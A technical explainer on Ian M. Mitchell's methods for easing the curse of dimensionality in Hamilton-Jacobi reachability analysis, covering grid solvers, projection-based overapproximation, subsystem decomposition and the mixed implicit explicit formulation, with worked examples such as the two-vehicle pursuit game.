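# Ian M. Mitchell's work on the curse of dimensionality in Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

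## How reachable sets are computed on a grid, and why the cost explodes

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability is a method from control theory for finding the states a machine must avoid if it is never to have an accident. An engineer describes how the machine moves and marks the states that count as accidents. The method then computes every state from which a disturbance or an opponent could still cause an accident, however well the controller steers. It can handle nonlinear motion, and it needs to know only the bounds of the disturbances. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) lists uses that include automatic aircraft landing, aerial refuelling and the control of quadrotor drones. The method's weakness is the amount of computation it requires. The usual solver needs a grid over all possible states, and that grid grows exponentially with the number of variables, a problem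 known as the "curse of dimensionality".

Ian M. Mitchell, who helped give the method its present form, is a professor of computer science at the University of British Columbia and received his doctorate from Stanford in 2002, according to his university profile page, *Ian Mitchell*. He has proposed two ways around the curse of dimensionality. The first, developed with his doctoral adviser Claire Tomlin, replaces one large computation with several smaller ones. The second, from 2011, takes certain variables off the grid. Both reduce the work of the full computation, which this section explains first.

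### The safety question

The goal is to find the states from which the controller cannot avoid failure. A state is the list of numbers that describes the system at one moment, such as its position, heading and speed, and the state dimension is the length of that list. The state changes in response to the control, which is the input we choose, and the disturbance, which covers everything else, such as wind, errors in the model or another pilot's actions. We assume the disturbance is as harmful as its known bounds allow.

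The target set is, slightly confusingly, the set of states to avoid. For two airliners at cruising altitude it would contain every state in which they are less than five miles apart. The reach set for time t contains the states from which the disturbance can bring the system into the target at exactly time t, whatever the control does. The reach tube contains the states from which it can do so at any time up to t. Safety calls for the tube, since a collision halfway through the period is still a collision. (Older papers often write "reachable set" for the tube, among them Mitchell and Tomlin (2002), in *Overapproximating Reachable Sets by Hamilton-Jacobi Projections*, which appeared in a journal in 2003.)

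A reach tube covers all the trajectories at once, whereas simulation follows one at a time and so can't rule out unsafe cases. Mitchell (2002) points out in *Application of Level Set Methods to Control and Reachability Problems* that even a few million runs might miss an isolated unsafe case.

The tube does not have to be exact either. An overapproximation is a set that is larger than the true tube but certain to contain it. Any state outside this larger set is also outside the true tube, so some control keeps it out of danger. If an engineer can show that the system never enters the larger set, the proof of safety is complete. The drawback is that some safe states are labeled unsafe, and a large enough overapproximation would label every state unsafe and be useless. Leaving out part of the true tube is much worse, because states from which no control can avoid danger would be labeled safe.

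### The game of two identical vehicles

Mitchell's standard example is a pursuit game that A. W. Merz analysed in 1972. Two identical vehicles move in the plane at a fixed speed of 5. Each can only steer, with a turn rate between −1 and 1. The pursuer tries to cause a collision, defined as a distance of 5 or less between the vehicles, and the evader tries to prevent one. The evader's turn rate a is the control, and the pursuer's turn rate b is the disturbance.

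Two positions and two headings make six variables. But a collision depends only on where the vehicles are relative to each other, so Mitchell and Tomlin fix the evader at the origin, facing along the first axis, and keep three: x₁ is how far ahead of the evader the pursuer is, x₂ how far to its left, and x₃ the pursuer's heading relative to the evader's. The motion is then

dx₁/dt = −5 + 5 cos x₃ + a x₂

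dx₂/dt = 5 sin x₃ − a x₁

dx₃/dt = b − a

The −5 comes from the evader's forward motion, which makes everything else appear to move backwards. The cosine and sine terms describe the pursuer's motion. The terms a x₂ and −a x₁ appear because the coordinate frame turns with the evader. We write f(x, a, b) for the whole right-hand side.

The target set is every state with √(x₁² + x₂²) ≤ 5. This condition doesn't depend on heading, so in the three-dimensional state space the target is a cylinder of radius 5 around the x₃ axis. At speed 5 and turn rate 1, a vehicle's minimum turning radius is also 5, so the ratio of collision distance to turning radius is 1. Mitchell (2001), in *Games of Two Identical Vehicles*, follows Merz in noting that only this ratio matters.

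### From a shape to an equation

A computer needs some way to store a shape like this one, and to store whatever the shape grows into. Mitchell uses an implicit representation: a function on the whole state space that is negative inside the set, zero on its boundary and positive outside. For the cylinder the obvious choice is

φ₀(x) = √(x₁² + x₂²) − 5

which is the distance left before a collision. Nothing in this restricts the set to being convex, or round, or even in one piece. If two parts of a set grow into each other, the function takes care of it without any special bookkeeping.

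The reach tube then comes from letting φ change as one looks further and further back from the moment t = 0. The rule for the change is a Hamilton-Jacobi equation:

D_t φ + min[0, H(x, p)] = 0, with φ(x, 0) = φ₀(x)

H(x, p) = max over a, min over b, of p · f(x, a, b)

D_t φ is the rate at which φ changes with time at a fixed state. The vector p is the gradient of φ, its slope in each state variable, so p · f is the rate at which φ changes as the system moves. The control a maximizes this rate, to keep the system away from danger, and the disturbance b minimizes it. H is the resulting rate. Solving backwards from t = 0 to t = −τ gives a value function, and the states where φ(x, −τ) ≤ 0 are the reach tube for a period of length τ.

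In "max, then min" the disturbance chooses second, so it can react to the control's choice at that instant but not to future choices. This slight advantage can enlarge the tube but never shrink it. In the vehicle game the order makes no difference, because each turn rate enters the equations in a separate term.

For the game one can work H out by hand:

H = 5(−p₁ + p₁ cos x₃ + p₂ sin x₃) + |p₁x₂ − p₂x₁ − p₃| − |p₃|

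The first absolute value is the evader's contribution and the second is the pursuer's. On the edge of the cylinder, if the pursuer is 5 units ahead and flying straight at the evader, H is −10 because the gap closes at 10 units per unit of time, and neither vehicle can turn quickly enough to change that at this instant. φ therefore decreases backward in time, and states slightly further ahead join the tube. If the two vehicles point the same way, H is 0 and the tube does not grow there. If the pursuer is 5 units behind the evader and pointing away from it, H is +10 because the vehicles are separating.

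The min with 0 is needed because of that last case. Without it, φ would rise at this state as one looked further back in time, and the state would drop out of the unsafe set because the vehicles will be well apart by time 0, even though they are in collision now. Solving the equation without the min gives the reach set, which depends only on whether the system is in the target at exactly time 0, so a controller could keep a state out of this set by driving through the target and out the other side. With the min, positive values of H are replaced by zero, so φ never rises as τ increases, and a state that has entered the tube stays in it.

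Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin (2005), in *A Time-Dependent Hamilton–Jacobi Formulation of Reachable Sets for Continuous Dynamic Games*, proved that this equation yields the reach tube. They give the disturbance an extra input, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the system's speed. At 0 the system freezes. A disturbance that has got the system into the target can freeze it there until time 0, so reaching the target at any time becomes the same as being in it at exactly time 0, a kind of game for which the theory already existed. Minimising over the extra number turns H into min[0, H]. In *A Robust Controlled Backward Reach Tube with (Almost) Analytic Solution*, Mitchell (2020) reports that Andre Platzer found a circular argument in one of the published proof's lemmas, and adds that the version in the 2002 thesis works with a slightly weaker claim containing a strict inequality. This seems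 to affect only states exactly on the edge.

φ usually develops kinks, where it has no gradient and so cannot satisfy the equation in the ordinary sense. The viscosity solution is the only continuous function that satisfies the equation wherever it is smooth and meets extra conditions at the kinks. Those conditions ensure that this function is the true value of the game.

### What the solver returns

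The solver lays a regular grid over the state space and stores φ at every node. It estimates the slopes of φ from neighbouring nodes, evaluates H, replaces the result with zero if it is positive, takes a small step back in time, and repeats. Mitchell's Toolbox of Level Set Methods, a MATLAB package first released in July 2004, does this for grids of any dimension. In *The Flexible, Extensible and Efficient Toolbox of Level Set Methods* (2007), Mitchell said he believed it was the first public code for the high-accuracy versions of these algorithms.

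In the vehicle game, the tube grows until τ is about 2.6 and then stops. If the pursuer can't force a collision by then, it can't force one at all. The tube is widest where the vehicles fly in opposite directions. Where they fly in the same direction, it is no wider than the original collision circle, because an evader can keep the distance constant by copying each of the pursuer's turns.

This game is a good test because Merz's analysis independently gives formulas for points on the boundary of the tube, except along one curve of sharp points that needs a numerical equation solver. Mitchell and colleagues checked their grid solution against about 240,000 such points. The largest error was about one grid cell and the average was under 3% of a cell, though the error can fall on either side of the true boundary. They also ran the method on roughly 1,600 cases from the air traffic control centre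 in Oakland, California. It detected every potential conflict and raised three false alarms. But two aircraft at high altitude are close to the easiest case, since this simple model predicts their motion well.

The same solution also gives a controller for the evader. Outside the tube, the evader may steer freely. On the boundary, it must use the turn rate that achieves the maximum in H, which is +1 if p₁x₂ − p₂x₁ − p₃ is positive and −1 if it is negative, where the slopes p are already on the grid. This is about as permissive as a safe controller can be, because it intervenes only when the evader has no other safe choice. In practice, Mitchell and Tomlin tighten the steering limits gradually as the state nears the boundary, since otherwise the steering would switch rapidly back and forth.

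### What the grid costs

All of this needs φ at every node. With 100 nodes along each dimension and 8 bytes per number, a single copy of φ takes:

| State dimension | Nodes | Memory for one array |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10,000 | 80 kB |
| 3 | 1 million | 8 MB |
| 4 | 100 million | 800 MB |
| 5 | 10 billion | 80 GB |
| 6 | 1 trillion | 8 TB |

And one copy isn't enough, because the solver also has to work out slopes in every direction.

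Computing time grows in the same way. Mitchell (2008), in *Eulerian Approaches to Backward Reachability*, reports a time of 20 minutes for the vehicle game in three dimensions. If the work per node stayed the same, adding a fourth variable with 100 nodes would raise that to about 33 hours, and six variables would take about 38 years. Computers have become much faster since 2008, but a hundredfold speed-up allows only one more variable in the same time. A coarser grid greatly reduces the computation but is less accurate. Some solvers save time by updating only the nodes near the boundary of the set, but the boundary of a six-dimensional set is five-dimensional, so the growth is still exponential.

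Mitchell's estimates of how many dimensions are practical have hardly changed. In his thesis, he aimed for "perhaps" five. The 2005 paper described computations in one to three dimensions as interactive, and those in four to five as slow but feasible given enough memory. Mitchell (2017), in *Scalable Calculation of Reach Sets*, put the tractable range at 2 to 4 and added that most real systems have 6 or more. His example, a quadrotor that moves only in a vertical plane, already needs six variables: two for position, two for velocity, one for the roll angle and one for its rate of change. *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026) still gives exponential grid cost as the reason the classical method is limited to low-dimensional systems.

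Other reachability methods scale far better because they store sets as polygons, ellipsoids or other shapes with a few parameters. Mitchell cites a 2019 analysis of a linear system with a billion dimensions and no inputs. For problems with a control and a disturbance working against each other, he offers a twelve-dimensional linear system as the comparison. Grid methods scale worse, but they can handle nonlinear motion, an opponent and sets of any shape at the same time.

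The vehicle game needs only three variables because it happens to have a symmetry. Changing to relative coordinates reduced the number of variables from six to three, and the size of each array from 8 TB to 8 MB, without losing any information. But if both vehicles can also change speed, their speeds become part of the state and the number rises to five. Adding a second pursuer to the original game brings it back to six.

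## Overapproximating a reachable set from its projections

Most systems lack the symmetry that reduces the vehicle game from six variables to three, so a smaller grid for them must omit relevant information. Mitchell and Tomlin's 2003 method solves several smaller problems, each of which leaves out some variables and assumes worst-case values for them. It then combines the solutions into a set that should contain the true reach tube.

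The idea came from Mitchell's earlier work with Mark Greenstreet in *Integrating Projections* (1998) and *Reachability Analysis Using Polygonal Projections* (1999). Mitchell and Greenstreet followed sets forward in time by projecting them onto planes and storing each projection as a polygon (Mitchell 2004, slides). The 2003 method instead stores each projection as a function on a grid, so the projections can have any shape.

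### A smaller equation for each projection

Take a system with three variables and keep only x₁ and x₃. The first step is to project the target set onto the x₁-x₃ plane, which gives something like its shadow. A point of the plane belongs to the projection if at least one value of x₂ puts the state inside the target. In the implicit representation this is

φ₁₃(x₁, x₃) = min over x₂ of φ₀(x₁, x₂, x₃)

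We return to three dimensions by letting x₂ take any value. The shadow becomes a prism that is infinitely long in the x₂ direction and contains the whole target. The x₁-x₂ and x₂-x₃ planes give two more prisms. The intersection of all three, which we call X, still contains the target.

Next, each projection has to grow backwards in time. In principle one could let the full system move the prism for a short time and project the result back onto the plane, but that would need the three-dimensional grid again. Mitchell and Tomlin avoid this by using the shape of the prism. Its φ doesn't change along x₂, so the slope p₂ is zero and the term p₂f₂ disappears from H. The missing variable now matters only where it appears in f₁ and f₃. Layers of the prism with different x₂ move at different speeds, so the prism tilts, and the layer that moves furthest outward determines the edge of the new shadow.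 It is therefore enough to take the worst x₂ at each point of the plane:

H₁₃ = max over a, min over b, min over x₂ in F₂, of p₁f₁(x, a, b) + p₃f₃(x, a, b)

The method solves the same equation with this reduced H on a two-dimensional grid. It treats the missing variable like the disturbance b.

F₂ is the range of values that x₂ may take. If x₂ could be any number, H₁₃ could be arbitrarily negative and the projection would grow without limit. The other projections supply the bounds:

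F₂(x₁, x₃) = all x₂ for which (x₁, x₂, x₃) lies in X

This is a slice through X along the x₂ direction. A slice through the true tube would be tighter, but the method is meant to avoid computing that tube. X should be larger than the true tube, so using it can only add growth. In practice, Mitchell and Tomlin widen X by a small multiple of the grid spacing because the slice could otherwise be empty at the boundary.

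The solver also clips projections against one another. Suppose x₁ runs from −1 to 1 in the x₁-x₂ projection but from −3 to 3 in the x₁-x₃ projection. No state in X has an x₁ outside the range −1 to 1, so the solver can cut the rest of the x₁-x₃ projection away. Without clipping, some projections can soon grow past the edges of their grids.

The method isn't limited to systems with three variables. A system with six has twenty projections onto three variables. With 100 nodes per dimension, storing φ for all twenty projections takes 160 MB, compared with 8 TB for the full six-dimensional grid. The saving in time is less certain, because the solver has to find the worst values of the three missing variables at every node. If it does this by trying every combination on a grid, it loses most of the gain in speed.

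### A rotating sphere

Mitchell and Tomlin's first example has no control or disturbance. The state simply rotates about the x₃ axis, once every 2 units of time:

dx₁/dt = −πx₂, dx₂/dt = πx₁, dx₃/dt = 0

They follow a sphere of radius 0.30, centred at x₂ = 0.55 with the other two coordinates at zero. They move it forwards in time, because that is easier to picture than a reach tube. (Moving forwards reverses a sign, so the missing variable should now maximise p · f. The preprint keeps the min, which looks like a slip.)

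In the x₁-x₃ plane, the sphere starts as a circle around the origin. How fast x₁ changes depends on x₂, which this projection omits. At the centre of the circle, x₂ can be anything from 0.25 to 0.85, so x₁ may change at any rate from −0.79 to −2.67. At the edge point x₁ = 0.30, x₂ can only be 0.55, so the rate is −1.73. The sphere keeps its shape, so its true projection stays a circle. The computed projection stretches along x₁ because some of its points may move faster than others, and after half a turn it has become a rectangle. The x₂-x₃ projection grows in the same way.

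The circle in the x₁-x₂ plane does not grow and remains the exact projection, because neither dx₁/dt nor dx₂/dt depends on x₃. Clipping against this circle also limits the growth of the other two projections. The combined set can be no larger than a cylinder that just encloses the sphere, which has 1.5 times the sphere's volume. Even at the start, the intersection of the three prisms has about 1.12 times the sphere's volume, because it can't reproduce the sphere exactly.

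### Two vehicles without a heading

For the pursuit game from the previous section, Mitchell and Tomlin use a single projection, onto the relative position (x₁, x₂). The missing variable is the relative heading x₃. It is an angle, so it already has the bounds 0 and 2π and needs no other projection to limit it. One can work out the reduced H by hand:

H₁₂ = −5p₁ + |p₁x₂ − p₂x₁| − 5√(p₁² + p₂²)

The pursuer's turn rate b drops out because it affects only the heading. In effect, the pursuer in the reduced game can point in any direction at any moment, while the evader still has to turn gradually. With the pursuer 5 units directly ahead, H₁₂ is −10, the same as for the head-on approach in the full game. With the pursuer 5 units behind, H₁₂ is 0 at the worst heading, so the set doesn't grow there.

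Computing the projection took less than one minute on a finer grid (Mitchell later reported 40 seconds), compared with 20 minutes for the full game. The result matched the projection of the true tube to within the grid's resolution, so no other overapproximation in this plane could have been noticeably tighter. Being able to turn instantly seems to give the pursuer little advantage here, presumably because a pursuer that starts with the best heading hardly needs to turn.

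The prism built on this projection is still much larger than the true tube. For example, when the pursuer is 8 units ahead of the evader, a collision is unavoidable if the pursuer is flying straight at the evader, but the state is safe if both are flying the same way. The prism ignores heading, so it marks both states as unsafe. An evader using it will avoid collisions but will also take unnecessary evasive action. Mitchell and Tomlin see the speed of the computation as a practical advantage, since one can quickly recompute the set if the vehicles' parameters change.

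### Is containment guaranteed?

The method is sound only if each computed projection contains the corresponding projection of the true tube. In their September 2002 preprint, Mitchell and Tomlin state this containment as a conjecture, which they formed after seeing the method work numerically. Mitchell does the same in his thesis, finished a month earlier.

Informally, this holds because the projection of any trajectory of the full system onto the x₁-x₃ plane is also a trajectory of the reduced system. The true value of x₂ always lies in the slice, so the reduced system can use that value at each moment and follow the projection exactly.

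The reduced equation may not compute the set of states from which such trajectories start. The theory behind the full equation assumes constant bounds on the inputs, but here the bounds on x₂ change with time and depend on x₁ and x₃. Mitchell and Tomlin knew of a result for bounds that depend on the state, but it covered only problems without a disturbance. They were not sure that a game with changing bounds obeys the dynamic programming principle, which lets one solve a long game as a series of short ones. Without that principle, the equation probably does not solve the game.

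A second problem is that the slices come from X, the set under construction. If one projection were too small, it would make the bounds on the others too tight, and the error could spread. A proof would have to show that if X contains the true tube at one moment, it still contains the tube after the next step.

Neither problem seems to arise for the two vehicles, although this is an inference that Mitchell and Tomlin do not make themselves. The heading ranges from 0 to 2π at every time and position, so it is an ordinary disturbance with constant bounds. The theorem of Mitchell and colleagues for the full equation should therefore apply to the reduced game too. The real heading is one of the choices open to that disturbance, so the prism should contain the true tube, apart from grid error.

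### When projections work badly, and what they cannot do

The rotating sphere behaves well because one of the planes contains the whole rotation. To see what happens otherwise, Mitchell and Tomlin tilt the axis of rotation by 45° and keep the same three planes. The motion becomes

dx₁/dt = −2.22x₂, dx₂/dt = 2.22(x₁ + x₃), dx₃/dt = −2.22x₂

Now the dynamics in every plane depend on a variable outside that plane. Even the x₁-x₂ projection, which was exact before, depends on the unknown value of x₃. No projection stays tight, so clipping removes little of the excess, and the overapproximation becomes much larger even though the sphere's motion is as simple as before.

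Projections don't have to follow the coordinate axes, and one can use any number of them. In this example, a plane through the x₂ axis and the diagonal between x₁ and x₃ would contain the rotation again, but that is easy to see only because we know how it was constructed. Mitchell and Tomlin had no general way to choose good projections and left the question open.

Some safety problems need a set that lies inside the true one. One example is computing an aircraft's safe flight envelope, the set of states from which the pilot can keep the aircraft within its limits. If the computed envelope is too large, it includes dangerous states. Prisms can't help here because each one extends to infinity in the missing direction, so it can't fit inside a bounded set.

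Mitchell and Tomlin suggest dividing each state by the square of its distance from the origin, which swaps the inside and the outside of the unit circle. If the circle is the safe envelope, this moves the unsafe states inside it, where projections can overapproximate them with a square. Transforming back turns the region outside the square into a cloverleaf that lies within the original circle and covers about 82% of its area. They were still investigating this idea when they wrote the preprint.

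### Exact answers from self-contained subsystems

For the untilted rotation, the result in the x₁-x₂ plane was exact because nothing in that plane depended on the missing variable. Chen, Herbert and Tomlin (2016) use this property in *Exact and Efficient Hamilton-Jacobi-based Guaranteed Safety Analysis via System Decomposition*. They look for self-contained subsystems, which are possibly overlapping groups of variables whose motion depends only on the group itself and the inputs.

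Their example is a car that moves at constant speed v and can only steer:

dx/dt = v cos θ, dy/dt = v sin θ, dθ/dt = ω

The car's position is (x, y), its heading is θ, and the control is the turn rate ω. The dynamics of (x, θ) don't depend on y, and those of (y, θ) don't depend on x. Suppose the car must stay out of a square obstacle where x and y both lie between −0.5 and 0.5. The square is the intersection of a vertical strip, which involves only x, and a horizontal strip, which involves only y. One computes a reach set for each strip on a two-dimensional grid, extends both sets to prisms in the full state space, and intersects the prisms.

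The result is exactly the reach set of the full car. If a state lies outside one of the prisms, some steering takes the car out of the corresponding strip, and therefore out of the square, at the final time. If a state lies in both prisms, every steering leaves the car in both strips, and so in the square. Combining the two smaller computations gave a result indistinguishable from that of the direct computation. With 251 grid points per dimension, the direct computation took about 80 minutes and the two smaller ones took about 30 seconds.

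In *Decomposition of Reachable Sets and Tubes for a Class of Nonlinear Systems* (2016), Chen, Herbert and colleagues extend the method and apply it to a quadrotor with ten variables. Near hover, its motion separates completely into a group of four variables for each horizontal direction and a group of two for the vertical. With N nodes per dimension, this reduces the number of grid nodes from N¹⁰ to N⁴ + N⁴ + N², or from 10²⁰ to about 200 million for N = 100. They use the method to find the states from which the quadrotor can reach a goal region despite wind.

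Exactness depends on the shape of the target and on which inputs the subsystems share. If a disturbance such as wind acts on both subsystems of the car, the worst-case wind may be different in each subsystem's calculation. The intersection can then be too large, but it still contains the true set. The error is more dangerous when the obstacle is the union of the two strips, so that the car must stay out of both. Each subsystem may be able to avoid its own strip, but if one requires a left turn and the other a right turn, the car can't do both. Combining the two results would then label an unsafe state as safe. This is the "leaking corner" problem, discussed in the next section.

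The theorem about the square also covers only the reach set, not the tube. Intersecting the two subsystems' tubes gives a set that contains the true tube but may be too large, because the car can cross the two strips at different times without entering the square. Chen and colleagues instead compute the reach set for every moment in the period and take the union. They prove that this union lies within the true tube, so any error leaves out states that belong in the tube, which is unsafe. They also claim that the union equals the tube if none of the reach sets is empty.

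A simple counterexample shows that the last claim is wrong. A vehicle on a line can vary its speed between 1 and 2 but can't stop. One obstacle occupies positions 0 to 1, another occupies 100 to 200, and the vehicle starts at −1.5. It must enter the first obstacle within 1.5 units of time. But it could still be short of the obstacle at any time before 1.5 if it drove slowly, and it could be past it at any time after 1.25 if it drove fast, so there is no single time at which it must be inside. The starting state therefore belongs to none of the reach sets, and because their union omits it, it is wrongly classed as safe. The second obstacle ensures that none of the reach sets is empty over a period of, say, 2. The proof goes wrong where it shows that one control leads into the target at a given time and concludes that every control does. In Chen and colleagues' test with the car, the union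 did match the tube they computed directly.

### State dependency graphs

Many systems don't split into self-contained parts, so the missing variables must again be treated as disturbances. Chen, Herbert and Tomlin (2016), in *Fast Reachable Set Approximations via State Decoupling Disturbances*, did this for a four-variable model of a plane and proved that their approximation errs in the desired direction. Li and Chen (2019), in *Guaranteed-Safe Approximate Reachability via State Dependency-Based Decomposition*, offered a more systematic way to choose which variables to keep together, a question Mitchell and Tomlin had left open.

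They draw a graph with one point per variable and an arrow from each variable to those that its rate of change depends on. They then divide the graph into small overlapping groups of connected variables. Their first example is a chain of four variables, in which the rate of z₁ depends on z₂, the rate of z₂ on z₃, and the rate of z₃ on z₄, while the control sets the rate of z₄. The groups are (z₁, z₂), (z₂, z₃) and (z₃, z₄). The first group lacks z₃, so the solver bounds z₃ at a given value of z₂ by looking up which values of z₃ lie in the second group's tube at that z₂. This lookup is the slice from the 2003 method, taken from a neighbouring group.

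The approximation took 2.5 seconds, compared with 420 seconds for the full four-dimensional computation, and the resulting tube was only slightly larger than the true one. In general, with k grid points per dimension, a group of N variables with M missing ones needs memory proportional to kᴺ and time proportional to kᴺ⁺ᴹ. Larger groups give a tighter approximation but need more memory.

Li and Chen also consider a six-variable model of a car that includes sideways sliding. Using groups of at most three variables, they computed a tube covering two seconds in 17 minutes. They had no exact tube to compare it with, so the amount of overapproximation is unknown. In simulation, a car that started outside the tube avoided the unsafe set, and one that started inside it did not.

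Li and Chen state containment as a theorem, but the proof seems to have a gap at the point that troubled Mitchell and Tomlin. The proof requires the reduced H to be no larger than the full H for every value of the missing variables. The algorithm takes the minimum only over the slice, so the inequality can fail for values outside it. Those values belong to states that the approximation already classifies as safe, and perhaps one can show that they never matter. But this would require proving that the moving bounds never exclude an unsafe state, and Li and Chen do not explicitly treat bounds that change with time and state.

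## Replacing a dimension with explicit bounds: systems with terminal integrators

When a projection leaves out a variable that the remaining variables depend on, the solver must assume that variable's worst value. But many machines have terminal integrators, which are variables that add up the effect of other variables over time and influence none of them. A quadrotor's position is one, because it depends on velocity but doesn't affect it. The mixed implicit explicit (MIE) formulation in Mitchell (2011), *Scalable Calculation of Reach Sets and Tubes for Nonlinear Systems*, takes such variables off the grid and stores only an upper and a lower bound for each.

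### Deriving the equation for a bound

The method needs a system of the form

dy/dt = f(y, u)

dxᵢ/dt = bᵢ(y), for i = 1, …, d_x

Here y is a list of d_y variables that may all depend on one another, and u is the input. Each xᵢ is a terminal integrator. In the six-variable model of a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane, the two position variables are terminal integrators, and y consists of the two velocities, the roll angle and its rate of change.

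With one terminal integrator, the formulation describes a set by an interval of x for each y:

ψ⁻(y) ≤ x ≤ ψ⁺(y)

With an implicit representation, we have to find the zeros of φ to locate the edge of the set. The functions ψ⁻ and ψ⁺ give the edge directly, so we don't need a grid in x. However, they can only represent a set that has no holes or separate pieces along the x direction.

Suppose the input is trying to bring the system into the target at time 0, as a pursuer would. Let ψ⁺(t, y) be the largest x at time t from which some input can still finish at or below the target's upper edge. A trajectory that runs exactly along this bound satisfies x(t) = ψ⁺(t, y(t)). Differentiating both sides with respect to time gives

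b(y) = D_t ψ⁺ + p · f(y, u)

where p is the slope of ψ⁺ in the y variables. The left side is simply the rate of change of x. A higher upper bound admits more starting states, so an input that wants to reach the target makes it as high as possible:

D_t ψ⁺ + H⁺ = 0, with H⁺ = max over u of p · f(y, u) − b(y)

The solver starts from the target's upper edge at time 0 and works backwards. The lower bound obeys the same equation with a minimum over u, since lowering it also admits more states. If the input is chosen to avoid the target, the maximum and minimum swap.

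The variable x no longer appears in the equation. Increasing the starting x by 3 raises x by 3 along the whole path and leaves y unchanged, so one number for each value of y replaces a column of grid nodes.

This derivation assumes that ψ⁺ has a slope everywhere. Mitchell justifies the equation more carefully by treating the bound as the solution of an optimal control problem. Over the period, x increases by the integral of b(y). The highest permissible starting x is therefore the target's upper edge at the final y, minus that integral, for whichever input makes the result largest. (The 2017 slides call this the smallest such x, which looks like a slip.)

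### A vehicle on a line

The simplest example is the double integrator, a vehicle on a line with position x and velocity y, whose acceleration u can be anything from −1 to 1:

dx/dt = y, dy/dt = u

Let the target be |x| ≤ 1 at any velocity. Then H⁺ = |p| − y, and for a period of length T the two equations have the solutions

ψ⁺ = 1 − yT + T²/2

ψ⁻ = −1 − yT − T²/2

The term yT is the distance the vehicle would coast, and T²/2 is how far full acceleration or braking can shift its final position. For T = 2 and y = 1, the reach set contains every x from −5 to 1. A vehicle that starts at −5 and accelerates fully covers 4 units and arrives at −1, the near edge of the target. One that starts at 1 and accelerates fully backwards stops at 1.5 after one second, then returns to 1.

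These bounds describe the reach set. To get the tube, we let the input freeze the system, as in the full equation. This replaces H⁺ with max[0, H⁺] for the upper bound and uses min[0, ·] for the lower one, so the interval can only widen. With T = 1 and y = 1, the reach set runs from −2.5 to 0.5 and the tube from −2.5 to 1. A vehicle at 0.8 starts inside the target but can't avoid leaving it within the second, so it is in the tube but not the reach set.

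The two bounds assume different inputs, full acceleration for one and full braking for the other. With a single terminal integrator, this causes no error in the reach set, provided the target contains at least one x for every y. Suppose one input leaves the vehicle below the target and another leaves it above. The vehicle can follow the first input for part of the period and then switch to the other. As the switching time varies, the final state moves continuously from one side of the target to the other, so it must land inside for some switching time.

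### What the bounds save

With n grid nodes per dimension, the costs are:

| Method | Nodes | Planar quadrotor, n = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Full grid | n^(d_y + d_x) | 1.6 × 10¹⁰ |
| One projection per terminal integrator | d_x · n^(d_y + 1) | 6.3 × 10⁸ |
| MIE | 2 · d_x · n^(d_y) | 2.5 × 10⁷ |

Each projection in the middle row keeps all of y and one xᵢ. At 8 bytes per number, one copy of the quadrotor's data takes 125 GB on the full grid, 5 GB with projections and 200 MB with MIE.

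Combining MIE with self-contained subsystems reduces the dimension further in this example. The quadrotor's horizontal motion doesn't depend on its vertical velocity, so the bounds on horizontal position need only three variables: horizontal velocity, roll angle and roll rate. The same is true in the vertical direction. Four bounds on three-dimensional grids take only 500,000 nodes.

The computation required still grows exponentially with d_y. The usual model of a quadrotor moving in three dimensions has twelve variables. Removing the three position variables leaves nine, which is far too many for a grid.

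### Pursuing an oblivious evader

The game of two identical vehicles doesn't fit the form. Its equations contain the terms a x₂ and −a x₁, so whenever the evader turns, each position variable affects the other. The collision circle also links x₁ and x₂, but MIE needs a separate range for each.

Mitchell therefore changes the game. The evader flies straight at speed 1 and doesn't react, the collision zone becomes a box, and the pursuer can change its speed v as well as its heading θ:

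dx₁/dt = −1 + v cos θ, dx₂/dt = v sin θ, dθ/dt = ω, dv/dt = a

The pursuer's turn rate ω and acceleration a each lie between −0.2 and 0.2, its speed lies between 1 and 3, and the period is 2. Both position variables are now terminal integrators.

Mitchell reports that MIE took 3.1 seconds on a grid of 65 × 100 nodes. Separate projections, which add a position variable with 151 nodes, took 541 seconds. Computing the tube on the full grid of 151 × 151 × 65 × 100 nodes, about 148 million, would have taken an estimated 30 hours. MIE was about 175 times as fast as the projections and, if the estimate is right, about 35,000 times as fast as the full computation.

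Both methods that need less computation overapproximate the tube. For a given heading and speed, they bound x₁ and x₂ separately, so the result in the x₁-x₂ plane is always a rectangle. The true tube usually slants across it. For example, a pursuer might start 2 units ahead of the evader and cross its path at right angles with speed 2, with a small collision box. The gap in x₁ closes after about two seconds, but by then the gap in x₂ has grown from zero to about 4. Each variable is within its own collision range at some point in the period, so the rectangle contains this state even though the vehicles never come close.

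It seems possible to remove this timing error with little computation. Chen and colleagues note that when the input is chosen to reach the target, the tube is exactly the union of the reach sets for all the moments in the period. One could therefore keep the bounds for each moment, form a rectangle from each, and take the union of the rectangles, which would follow the slant of the true tube. The union would still be too large, because the pursuer's input could differ between x₁ and x₂.

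For the evader these errors are on the safe side, and Mitchell calls the results "pessimistic but sound".

### Systems and targets that do not fit

Whether a system has terminal integrators can depend on the coordinates. If the axes in the two-vehicle game kept a fixed direction instead of turning with the evader, the rate of change of the relative position would depend only on the two headings. The system would then have terminal integrators, and a square around the collision circle could serve as the target. But the evader and the pursuer would have opposing inputs, which Mitchell still listed as an open question for MIE in 2017.

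The target can cause difficulties even when the dynamics fit. Suppose the vehicle on a line has to arrive with position |x| ≤ 1 and velocity |y| ≤ 1. At a velocity of 1.5, no x is permissible. To represent this, the bounds can either cross, so that the lower one lies above the upper one, or jump at |y| = 1. If they cross, it isn't clear how far apart they should be where the set is empty, although the values there affect their neighbours as the solver works backwards. The switching argument above also no longer holds, because the final state can now pass around the target. If the bounds jump, they are discontinuous, but the usual theory of viscosity solutions assumes they are continuous. Mitchell had no general answer to either problem in 2017.

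Mitchell has looked for larger classes of systems as well. The 2011 work covers integrators whose rate also depends linearly on their own value. The 2017 list includes the unstable version of these, in which x tends to run away from its starting value, and asks whether monotone systems might qualify too. (In a monotone system, raising the starting values never lowers the later ones.)

### Leaking corners

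Suppose a vehicle in the plane can move in any direction with speed at most 1, and has one second to reach the origin. If we consider each axis alone, it can get there from any distance up to 1. Combining the two results gives a square, which contains (0.9, 0.9). But this point is 1.27 from the origin, so the vehicle would need a speed of 1.27 to arrive in time. The true reach set is a disc of radius 1. The parts of the square outside the disc are the leaking corners, which make up about 21% of the square's area.

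The square is a sound overapproximation if the vehicle is an attacker and the origin is something to protect. But if the vehicle needs to reach the origin, the square includes starting points from which it will arrive late.

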